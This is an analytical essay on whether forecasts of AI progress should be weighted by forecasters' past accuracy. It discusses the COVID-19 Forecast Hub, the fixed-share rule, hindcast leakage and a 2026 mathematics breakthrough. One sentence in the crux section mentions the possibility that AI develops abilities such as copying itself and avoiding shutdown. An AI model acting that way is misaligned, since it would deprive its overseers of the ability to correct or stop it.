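A small gain is also hard to confirm. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard accuracy tests generally can't distinguish between combinations that use the same forecasts with different weights. Even if performance weights helped AI forecasters slightly, the forecasters might never find out.

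*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) discusses possible causes besides estimation error. Sudden changes in the economy make old weights misleading, and when forecasts are weak, there is little to gain from telling them apart. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) considers equal performance a plausible default assumption when there is no good evidence of differences in skill.

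### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub tested weighting forecasts by past performance. From April 2020, it combined many teams' forecasts of deaths, and later of reported cases, one to four weeks ahead. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention based its official forecasts on the combined forecasts.

Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, compared several ways of combining forecasts from different teams. The untrained method took the median of all the teams' forecasts, counting every team equally. The trained method picked the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave more weight to the better teams among them.

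While the researchers were developing the methods, the trained version did better for both cases and deaths. They then stopped changing the methods and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The trained version still did better for deaths but did worse for cases.

A few teams were consistently good at forecasting deaths. Ray and colleagues think this is because reported cases gave advance warning of deaths. Nothing gave similar warning of cases, and the best teams at forecasting them kept changing. In July 2021, only one team's model predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It then predicted continued growth as the wave began to recede, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. The trained method had begun to give that model more weight just as its performance collapsed. The same thing happened with another model during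 the Omicron wave.

Limiting each team's weight helped. When the researchers reran the case forecasts with different limits, those of 20% to 30% worked best, and the Hub adopted a 30% limit in January 2022. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers chose the limit after seeing the results.

The trained method also did worse in Europe, for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so in many places only a few of the ten selected teams had made a forecast. The researchers suspected this was the reason but did not test it.

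### When do performance weights win?

Performance weights have done best where forecasters differed a lot in skill. In the 33 expert studies, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. With differences that large, ten test questions can be enough to identify many of the experts who deserve little weight.

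AI frameworks might differ this much, but there is little evidence that they do. Across all resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, for example, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

Weighting by past performance also requires the ranking of forecasters to be stable. In this respect, AI forecasting looks more like forecasting COVID-19 cases than deaths. AI experts did better than skilled forecasters on the tournament's AI results but worse in Steinhardt's contests. These comparisons involve different people and few questions, so they don't prove that the ranking keeps changing, but they give no reason to expect one group to stay ahead.

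Performance weights also work better when all forecasters answer the same questions. Members of an expert panel normally do, but AI frameworks often answer different questions, as the European COVID-19 models often did.

For the four families of AI framework, weights close to equal are the safest choice. Someone who wants to use the record could fit weights by stacking, shrink them heavily toward equal, and cap the weight of any one framework. It would also be reasonable to reduce the weight of any framework that has done very badly.

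Performance weights are more promising within a framework than between frameworks, because the individual members of a platform or panel differ more in skill than groups do. Metaculus already weights its users by past performance, although its results on AI questions were mixed.

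## Does past skill last when the pace or kind of progress changes?

Anyone who weights AI forecasts by past scores assumes that skill will carry over from questions about next year to questions about 2050, from benchmark scores to effects in the world, and from one regime to another. A regime change is a change in the process that drives progress, after which old patterns may no longer hold. Mathematics clearly went through one in 2026, but whether AI progress as a whole did is still disputed.

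### From short-range to long-range questions

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts about both the near and far future. The Forecasting Research Institute compared their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The institute compared forecasters' short-range accuracy with their beliefs about long-range risks, because nobody can yet measure the accuracy of forecasts about 2100. A correlation of zero could mean that short-range skill doesn't help in judging those risks. But it could also arise if skilled forecasters judge them better and less skilled ones err too high about as often as too low. Luck in the short record would also pull any real correlation towards zero.

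If accuracy on these 38 questions is unrelated to beliefs about 2100, giving accurate participants more weight would hardly change the group's average long-range forecast, whether or not the weights reflect skill.

People with good short-range records also disagree about AI. Sempere notes that Samotsvety, his own team of successful forecasters, expected more transformative change from AI than the superforecasters in the tournament did. A planner who trusts proven forecasters would still have to choose between these two groups.

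Short-range forecasting may teach habits that are wrong for long-range forecasts. Expecting things to change more slowly than they seem to be changing works well for questions that close in three months, but it could be a serious mistake over 20 years. Forecasters may not notice the mistake, because they often can't tell where their intuitions come from and get very few chances to check a 20-year forecast and improve.

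There is little direct evidence on long-range accuracy. In earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts' political forecasts were little better than chance five years ahead. In a 2023 study that Sempere cites, experts who forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. That looks more encouraging, but a low score is easy to get when events are rare. If 8% of the events happened, someone who gave each of them an 8% chance would also score about 0.07. Slow-moving variables are also a poor guide to AI, which has been changing fast.

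### From benchmarks to effects in the world

A forecaster who predicts benchmark scores well can still be wrong about AI's economic effects. The respondents to AI Digest's survey, for example, forecast benchmark scores fairly well but badly underestimated revenue. Forecasting economic effects also requires assumptions about prices, regulation and how quickly companies change the way they work, and a record of forecasting benchmarks doesn't test any of these.

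Scoring forecasts of real-world effects directly would be better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* includes several. The median expert expected that, by 2030, AI would assist with 18% of US work hours and use 7% of US electricity, and autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips.

These quantities are harder to measure than benchmark scores. The panel's organisers told respondents that AI was assisting with about 2% of work hours, but a newer version of their source gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. A forecast of 18% implies a ninefold rise from 2%, but a little more than a fourfold rise from the new midpoint of 4.1%. If researchers are this unsure about the present, they may also struggle to score forecasts for 2030.

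Forecasting questions can also define automation too narrowly. Sempere points out that companies often don't automate a job as it exists. A restaurant owner might redesign the menu and service so that machines can handle them, instead of building a robot waiter. Portable music players changed how people listen to music without automating concert halls. A question about the share of existing tasks that AI can do would miss these changes.

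### Rules that work until something changes

Always predicting no change can work well for a long time and then fail when it matters most. Sempere gives the example of a pandemic or other catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. After ten years without one, Bayesian averaging would weight forecasters who say 0% only 1.2 times as heavily as those who correctly say 2%.

The problem is bigger when forecasters disagree more. Suppose one framework gives a 20% chance each year that AI progress will speed up sharply, and another gives 5%. They start with equal weights, and five years pass without a speed-up. The first framework's weight falls to 30%, even though there is a one in three chance of five years without a speed-up if that framework is exactly right. If the speed-up comes in the sixth year, the first framework's weight rises to 63%, too late for a planner who had to prepare for that year.

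### The break in mathematics

AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected notable conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when they were proposed and resolved. The results fit a half-life of about 100 years, so about half of the conjectures were still open a century after they were proposed. A forecaster using this rule would expect mathematicians to resolve about 0.7% of open conjectures each year.

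That would have been a good forecast for decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) tracked the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. From 1992 to 2025, mathematicians resolved fewer than 32 of them, which is less than one a year, and never more than four in any year. Then 32 were resolved in about six months of 2026, during a wave of AI results. The half-life rule would have predicted about a third of one problem in that time. The two lists of problems differ, and AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort its data, but neither could explain a roughly 90-fold gap.

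The most famous of these results was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it on 20 November 2026 after working with Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day.

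The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Before 2026, people had solved only one. OpenAI had released a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

Forecasters had made many predictions about these problems. A Metaculus question by isinlor (2020) lists several of the site's forecasts from November 2025. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the forecast for the Riemann hypothesis then changed. An older Metaculus question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* by clearthis and Caracoa, had a deadline of July 2025. The table compares these with a forecast from the expert panel.

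| Event | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | Before the deadline | 1% | Did not happen |
| Anyone solves the next Millennium problem | November 2025 | Median of September 2031 | September 2026 |
| Anyone proves the Riemann hypothesis | November 2025 | Median of December 2059 | November 2026 |
| Same | July 2026 | 2040s | November 2026 |
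| Same | Just before the proof | About 2035 | November 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem, or substantially helps, by 2040 | 2025 | Median of 60% among experts | Happened in 2026 |

The 1% forecast gets an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001. A forecast giving AI a 10% chance would have scored 0.01, so the more sceptical forecasters had the better record before progress changed. Their forecast may well have been right for July 2025, but correctly predicting that nothing would happen by then gave no information about who would be right about 2026.

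Metaculus users learned from the news. In 12 months, their forecast date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis became more than 20 years earlier, but at 2035 it was still about nine years too late. Mowshowitz notes that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so people who were paying attention probably expected a proof somewhat before 2035, though nowhere near as early as 2026.

The experts on the panel disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. The median forecast for 2027 was only 10%. All the groups gave similar answers, so changing the relative weights of experts and superforecasters would not have helped much.

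Some small markets came closer. In one play-money market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, traders at one point gave a 25% chance of a proof, most of it to collaboration between humans and AI. In another, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, traders put the chance at 31%. But the first had only 16 traders and very little play money at stake, so a scorer would have had no reason to single it out in advance.

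Even knowing about the earlier breakthroughs didn't help much. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) says the proof was a huge surprise even after OpenAI had released hundreds of results in October. Claude put the chance of success within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest mistake was overlooking that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

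Forecasters may then have overcorrected. In one real-money market, the implied probability that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction, although he thinks the original 5% was too low.

#### When the wording lags behind the event

Some of these forecasts may not be scored for years. *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute called the proof historic but has not awarded the prize, because its rules require mathematicians to understand and broadly accept a proof. The market with the 25% forecast requires peer review and publication in a prestigious journal, so it could still resolve to "no proof" if publication takes too long.

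Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), is even stricter because it requires the AI to work alone and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 18 forecasters gave a median date of August 2035. Alpöge's proof meets neither condition, so it doesn't affect their score. A scorer who followed each question's wording would conclude that some forecasters were badly wrong about AI and mathematics in 2026 and that others might still be right, even if they all had the same view of what AI could do.

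### Did AI progress as a whole speed up?

One example of a change in pace comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

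But loss was a poor guide to what AI could do even before the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the improvement in that period came from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and get rewards for good results. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, publishes the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and also warns that loss leaves out these gains. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that among publicly downloadable reasoning models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index at a fixed loss still rose about half as fast as the best models' scores.

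The sharp bend may instead mostly show one company catching up. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. METR was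 confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but much less certain of its guess that AI caused about 80% of it.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same about a year later. If both companies had the same one-off speed-up at different times, the industry did not speed up twice. That would fit METR's lower figure for all developers, but it doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI, which METR assessed using interviews and internal data as well as benchmarks.

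A change in the pace or kind of progress can also affect some measures and not others. When Epoch AI looked for the earlier acceleration around reasoning models, it found it in three of its four metrics. The fourth was based on a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, which may be unlike the tasks companies were training them on. More recently, METR tried to explain in a note why the loss of OpenAI's models has departed from its trend while two capability indices have not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs.

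A forecaster who extrapolated loss would have had an excellent record until February and a terrible one since. Someone who extrapolated the Epoch Capabilities Index would have done much better in 2026. There is fairly strong evidence that progress has accelerated somewhat, but the amount depends on the company and the measure.

### Which frameworks allowed for a break?

Rules based on historical frequencies did not allow for the break in mathematics. A simple trend extrapolation doesn't allow for a change of pace either, unless the forecaster adds one. People who answer surveys or forecast on platforms can allow for any change they think of. The panel's experts gave an average of 23% to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 and 28% to one in which progress levels off near its current state.

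The AI Futures Project's models came closest to predicting a general speed-up, because they include AI doing AI research. But even the August version assigned only a small probability to the speed-up that METR estimated in November, so a model can include the right cause and still get its timing badly wrong.

Scores from before the break would not have given these models extra weight. In February 2026, progress was about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, so a scorer would probably have given the scenario less weight than a simple trend. In November, the scorer would have had to reverse that judgement on one important measure.

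AI forecasting may have one advantage over pandemic forecasting because breaks in the trend could be common. If progress changes pace every year or two, scorers could eventually learn which frameworks allow for such changes. But they would have to score each framework's probability of a change as well as its forecasts of next month's benchmark results.

### The fixed-share rule

Bayesian averaging reacts slowly to a break because a framework with a long winning record builds up an enormous lead. In *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998), Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth proposed a remedy called the fixed-share rule. It updates the weights as usual after each question, then takes a fixed share of the total and divides it equally among all N frameworks:

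new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/N

Here α is the share of the weight to redistribute. A framework that has done badly therefore always keeps some weight and can recover quickly if it starts to do well.

Suppose that on each of ten questions, framework A gives the actual outcome a probability of 60% and framework B gives it 20%, so A does better by a ratio of 3 to 1 each time. Then the pace or kind of progress changes, and B does better by the same ratio on each of the next ten questions.

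With Bayesian averaging, A leads by 59,049 to 1 after its ten wins, and ten losses would bring the two frameworks level. If α is 5%, A's lead after ten wins is only about 26 to 1, a weight of 96%. A's weight then falls to 88% after one loss, 69% after two, and 43% after three, which puts B ahead.

| Rule | Log score, first ten questions | Log score, next ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −9.2 | −9.2 | −18.3 |
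| Bayesian averaging | −5.8 | −15.4 | −21.2 |
| Fixed share (5%) | −6.0 | −8.3 | −14.3 |

Bayesian averaging does best before the change and worst after it. Over all 20 questions, it does worse than ignoring the record completely.

The fixed-share rule never gives the better framework full weight, so it scores slightly worse than that framework in a long calm period. It would give 58.5% to the actual outcome of each question where A gives 60%, a loss of about 0.025 per question on the log score. After 100 calm questions, the fixed-share forecast would be about 3.1 points behind A, while the Bayesian forecast would be only 0.7 behind. But fixed share loses about 7 fewer points in the ten questions after the break, which would offset its losses on roughly 280 calm ones.

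The best value of α depends on how often the leading framework changes, which nobody knows for AI. With two frameworks, setting α to 5% amounts to assuming that the leader changes about once every 40 questions. A larger value makes the weights adapt faster after a change but leaves more weight on the weaker framework when the leader stays the same.

Correlated questions could also make the rule adjust too much. If one breakthrough settles three questions on the same day, that alone could put B ahead of A. The P versus NP market shows how far a forecast can jump after one surprise. Updating once per event, using the average log score across the questions it settled, would be safer.

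If the best framework can change after any question, today's leader is a less certain choice for questions further in the future. The amount by which its weight exceeds an equal share shrinks by 5% with each question that resolves in between. After 40 such questions, A's weight of 96% falls to about 56%. If ten separate AI questions resolved each year, that would be the right weight for a forecast only four years away, and the weights for a 2050 forecast would be practically equal.

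### Should frameworks that model causes get extra weight?

The fixed-share rule can only respond after a framework has started to fail, but someone who understands why a trend exists might be able to say in advance when it will stop. *AI 'time horizons' are mostly not about time* argues that METR's trend is hard to trust because its fairly steady rise reveals no deeper mechanism, so nobody can tell which changes would break it.

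If gw is right about OpenAI's loss curve, a forecaster who knew in 2025 that OpenAI had a pretraining problem and was close to solving it could have predicted a sudden drop in loss. No extrapolation of the earlier data would have predicted it. A forecasting method that models causes could therefore deserve more weight after the pace or kind of progress changes than its past scores would justify, especially if it had identified the cause beforehand.

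The objection is that this lets unchecked judgement back in, because anyone whose preferred framework has a poor record can claim that the old regime is over. Causes are also easy to propose after the event. People have already attributed the 2026 acceleration to AI-assisted research, a late switch to reasoning models and the end of a pretraining problem, which have different implications for 2027. A model that includes a mechanism can also be inaccurate. Cotra's biological anchors model included one but greatly underestimated progress in algorithms.

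Sempere quotes Dan Luu's review of futurists' predictions, which gives some support to both sides. The relatively accurate futurists knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes. Those who applied a few big ideas to everything mostly did badly, even when the ideas were correct. This favours detailed causal knowledge, but also suggests that a plausible theory is not enough without a habit of checking predictions.

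A reasonable compromise is to reserve a limited share of the weight, perhaps a fifth, for frameworks that model causes, and to set that share before seeing their forecasts. In return, forecasters using these frameworks would have to publish short-range predictions that could prove them wrong. The explanations for OpenAI's loss curve can already be tested this way. If the company was mainly catching up, the decline in loss should slow once it has used up its backlog of research. If AI is doing a growing share of the work, loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster, and other companies that rely as heavily on AI should see a similar trend.

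## Can the record be made longer?

Researchers can learn more about AI forecasting frameworks without waiting decades. They can test frameworks on past data, ask more or better questions about the next few years, score forecasts before the outcomes are known, or practise on simulated futures. AI programs can also produce forecasts much faster than people can. All of these add scores, but the evidence often grows much less than the number of scores does.

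### Hindcasts of AI trends

To run a hindcast, a researcher fixes a framework's rules, such as which data to use and what kind of curve to fit. The researcher then applies the rules to data up to a past date, scores the forecasts against what happened next, and repeats this with later dates.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of many technologies. They usually fitted each trend to six years of data and then made every forecast that they could check against the remaining years. A 20-year series gives 105 forecasts this way, but they overlap heavily. A forecast from 2010 to 2015 shares four years with one from 2011 to 2016, so a surprise in 2013 would affect both.

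*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) ran a hindcast of six methods for predicting AI benchmark scores, using 38 language models. Three methods started from a model's release date, which makes them a form of trend extrapolation, and the other three started from the computing power used to train it. Some predicted a benchmark score directly, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and converted it into a score. That measure was either a summary of results on other benchmarks or an Elo rating, which reflects how often people prefer a model's answers to those of its rivals.

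The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the earliest group and tested it on the next, then fitted it to the two earliest groups and tested it on the third, and so on. These are the typical errors for the best models of each period, in percentage points:

| Intermediate step | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
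| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did better in two of the three rows, even though the compute methods had an unfair advantage. They used the actual computing power of the models they were predicting, which a real forecaster would also have had to predict. But the hindcast is weak evidence of how well the methods forecast several years ahead, because some of the test periods lasted only two months.

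Pimpale and colleagues then made real forecasts for January 2026, using release dates and Elo ratings. They predicted top scores of 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench. The best scores at the end of 2025 were 80.9% and 82%, so the forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 too low on Cybench. They also predicted that AI would match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, but AI had passed that level by the end of 2025. They had warned that progress might be faster than they predicted because their data came mostly from before reasoning models.

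Compute anchor models are harder to test this way because companies have stopped publishing the necessary data. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined public records for 62 selected AI systems. Only seven had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon, and none of the closed systems released in 2026 had a compute estimate.

### How the outcome leaks into a hindcast

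Someone who runs a hindcast in 2026 knows what happened in 2025. That knowledge can influence the result even if the hindcast uses only data through 2023.

Hindsight can affect the choice of curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical analysis of time horizons, found that the data give little reason to prefer one growth curve over another, although forecasts depend heavily on which curve is used. A researcher who knows that progress sped up can therefore choose an accelerating curve and defend it as reasonable.

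The choice of series is another problem. Nobody could have extrapolated METR's time horizon in 2021, because METR introduced the measure in 2025 and calculated the earlier values retrospectively. Researchers also tend to remember mainly the benchmarks that turned out to be useful.

The starting date can matter just as much. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They showed that a straight line fitted up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They deliberately chose a difficult date, just as reasoning models arrived. A less careful researcher could have started the forecast a few months later and reported a better result.

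A model can also match the data closely because researchers used the same data to build it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) compared a model's predictions with the number of AI systems trained between 2020 and 2023 using more than certain amounts of computing power. Every count fell within the model's 90% range, and half of the non-zero counts exactly matched its median prediction. This would be strong evidence of forecasting skill only if the researchers had built the model without the counts from those years.

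Even a little leakage can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, worked out the effect for language models, but the arithmetic also applies to people. Suppose a forecaster would have given an event a 40% chance without leakage, and it happened. The Brier score would be 0.36. If knowing the outcome moves the forecast halfway towards it, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, three-quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0.

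Researchers can reduce leakage by using rules published before the test period, running the hindcast from every possible date, and including every series on a list that already existed. Cotra's 2020 model suits this because its assumptions are on record. Few other AI frameworks have rules that were published that early, so most hindcasts will have to use rules written by people who already know the outcome.

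### More questions about the next few years

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids leakage by collecting its panel's forecasts before the outcomes are known. It plans to continue its monthly surveys through 2028 and is starting to repeat questions. In spring 2026, it asked panellists to update an answer from the first survey, which should eventually show who revises their forecasts in the right direction.

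The panel's organisers also plan to look for "schools of thought", groups of people whose forecasts are similar across many questions. They will use clustering algorithms to find the groups and read the panellists' written explanations to understand them. These groups could be more useful than professions for weighting frameworks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the total variation in expert forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. But computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers as groups, so something other than profession must explain most of the disagreement.

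A school of thought might not correspond to a framework, though. People who extend trends and people who reason from computing power could both expect fast progress, and an algorithm given only their forecasts might put them in the same group. To learn about frameworks, the organisers would also need to sort panellists by their reasoning, and they should do so before the questions resolve so that the results can't influence the grouping.

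Adding questions about more benchmarks would help less than it seems. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested how well a new model's benchmark scores can be predicted from a few of its other scores. Across 27 models, five known scores predicted the rest to within about 5 percentage points, and ten to within about 2.6. Once five benchmark questions have resolved, a scorer will often learn little more from a sixth about how good the new model is, though it could still show whether a framework can forecast that particular benchmark.

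Many of the results also come from one source. In Costa's sample, METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results. The sample has 16 sources, but Costa calculated that it is as concentrated as if only 1.85 sources had contributed equally. If METR's tasks are unusual in some way, all 52 of its results will reflect that.

A long series of questions also has to remain usable when the measurements change. Costa compared seven AI systems that METR had measured with both its old and new sets of tasks. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a fourfold increase on the old scale would be about a 5.3-fold increase on the new one. That difference is enough to change which forecast looks best. The estimate is rough because it uses only seven systems, but it shows why a question should specify which set of tasks counts.

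### Questions that divide the frameworks

Scorers can learn more from a question if the frameworks disagree about it. Suppose frameworks A and B start with equal weights. On one question, A gives 10% and B gives 60%. On several others, A gives 45% and B gives 55%. Bayesian averaging would change B's weight like this after a single question:

| Forecasts by A and B | B's weight if the event happens | B's weight if it doesn't |
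|---|---|---|
| 10% and 60% | 86% | 31% |
| 45% and 55% | 55% | 45% |

Raising B's weight to 86% would take nine questions with forecasts of 45% and 55%, all resolving in B's favour. In practice, some would go the other way. If one of the frameworks gives the true probabilities, its average lead on the log score is 0.02 for each of these questions. On the question with forecasts of 10% and 60%, its average lead is 0.55 if A is right and 0.75 if B is right. That one question therefore provides on average as much evidence as about 27 to 37 independent questions on which the frameworks nearly agree.

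One question can still mislead. If A's 10% forecast is correct, the event will happen one time in ten, and B will then get most of the weight by luck. A scorer would want several such questions whose outcomes have separate causes.

Short-range questions on which the frameworks disagree are hard to find. Frameworks that disagree about 2050 may give almost the same forecasts for 2030, as the biological anchors model and Davidson's model do. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute searched for short-range questions that could settle a related disagreement, about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation) by 2100.

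The institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about this risk and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, discussing and forecasting. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. Their task was to find "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk.

The two groups hardly converged. The concerned participants' median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, partly for reasons unrelated to the discussions, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to shrink the gap between the estimates of a typical pair of participants with opposing views by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage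 points.

At least half of the participants in each group expected some question to be more useful than this to them personally, at 5% to 10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen. For example, a concerned participant might put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, then lower it to 6% if an event with a 20% chance happened, or raise it to 30% if it didn't. But the two groups mostly valued different questions. Common subjects of debate, such as AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its capabilities, were not strong cruxes for either group.

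These results concern a disagreement about risk, not about when AI will reach some capability. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. Short-range questions might be more informative about the pace of progress, which people can observe every year. The estimates show how participants expected to change their minds, but participants may react differently when they learn the answers.

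Writing better questions seems possible. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about events that would change their view of the risk of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their minds, taking into account how likely the event was. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The sample was small and the process took a lot of work, but the result suggests that popularity is a poor guide to which questions will settle a disagreement.

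### Scoring before anyone knows the answer

Forecasts can also be scored against other people's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a method called reciprocal scoring, in which organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. Even when the question is about 2050, forecasters can learn within days how well they predicted the other team's median.

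Reciprocal scoring assumes that the best way to predict what careful, skilled people will say is to work out the right answer. This fails if the teams collude or both settle for an obvious guess, so the organisers need rules that discourage these strategies. Karger and colleagues say that reciprocal scores correlate highly with ordinary accuracy, at least over short periods. They recommend asking for both reciprocal and ordinary forecasts whenever possible, so researchers can check whether the correlation holds.

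The main weakness of reciprocal scoring, as with measuring closeness to the consensus, is that skilled forecasters may all be wrong in the same way. For example, suppose that in July 2026 each team's median gave a 1% chance that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of the year. Under reciprocal scoring with a squared error, a forecaster who said 1% would get a perfect score of 0, and one who said 30% would get a worse score of 0.084. If a proof appeared in November, their Brier scores would be 0.98 and 0.49, so the forecaster whom reciprocal scoring had penalised would have the much better score.

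Reciprocal scoring is therefore a poor way to weight frameworks. It is more useful for identifying careless forecasters within a panel or judging which questions are worth asking.

### A perfect-model test for AI

Climate scientists test their weights by treating one model's output as the truth. The following design for a similar test of AI frameworks is a proposal, not an established method:

1. Write each framework as a program that can generate possible histories of the same measures, such as time horizons and benchmark scores.
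2. Use one framework to generate a history from 2020 to 2045, add realistic measurement errors, and pretend that it really happened.
3. Show the other frameworks its early years, one at a time. Score their forecasts and calculate weights.
4. Use the weights to combine their forecasts for the later years, and compare the result with equal weighting.
5. Repeat this with many histories and with each framework as the truth.

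An invented example shows what such a test could reveal. Three frameworks predict that some measure of AI ability will double twice in the first year. Under Steady, it doubles twice every year after that. Under Accelerating, the yearly number of doublings grows by 20% each year, and under Slowing it shrinks by 20%. The predicted totals after two years are 4.0, 4.4 and 3.6 doublings, respectively.

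The table shows what happens if a scorer sets weights after two years, in inverse proportion to squared error, and uses them to forecast the total after ten years:

| Framework treated as the truth | Weights on the other two | Weighted forecast | Equal-weight forecast | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | Steady 80%, Slowing 20% | 18 | 14 | 52 |
| Slowing | Steady 80%, Accelerating 20% | 26 | 36 | 9 |
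| Steady | Accelerating 50%, Slowing 50% | 30 | 30 | 20 |

Weighting helps in two of the three cases and makes no difference in the third. But when Accelerating is correct, both forecasts are far too low, because no weighting of Steady and Slowing can predict more progress than Steady does.

This assumes perfect measurements. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of roughly 0.9 doublings. With errors that large, the scorer would give Slowing more weight than Steady about a quarter of the time if Accelerating were true. If Steady were true, a measurement just 0.4 doublings too high would give Accelerating all the weight and raise the forecast from 30 to 52, further from the true total of 20. After four years, the frameworks would be much further apart, and the scorer would almost never favor Slowing if Accelerating were true. A full version of the test could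 estimate how long a record must be for weighting to be worthwhile.

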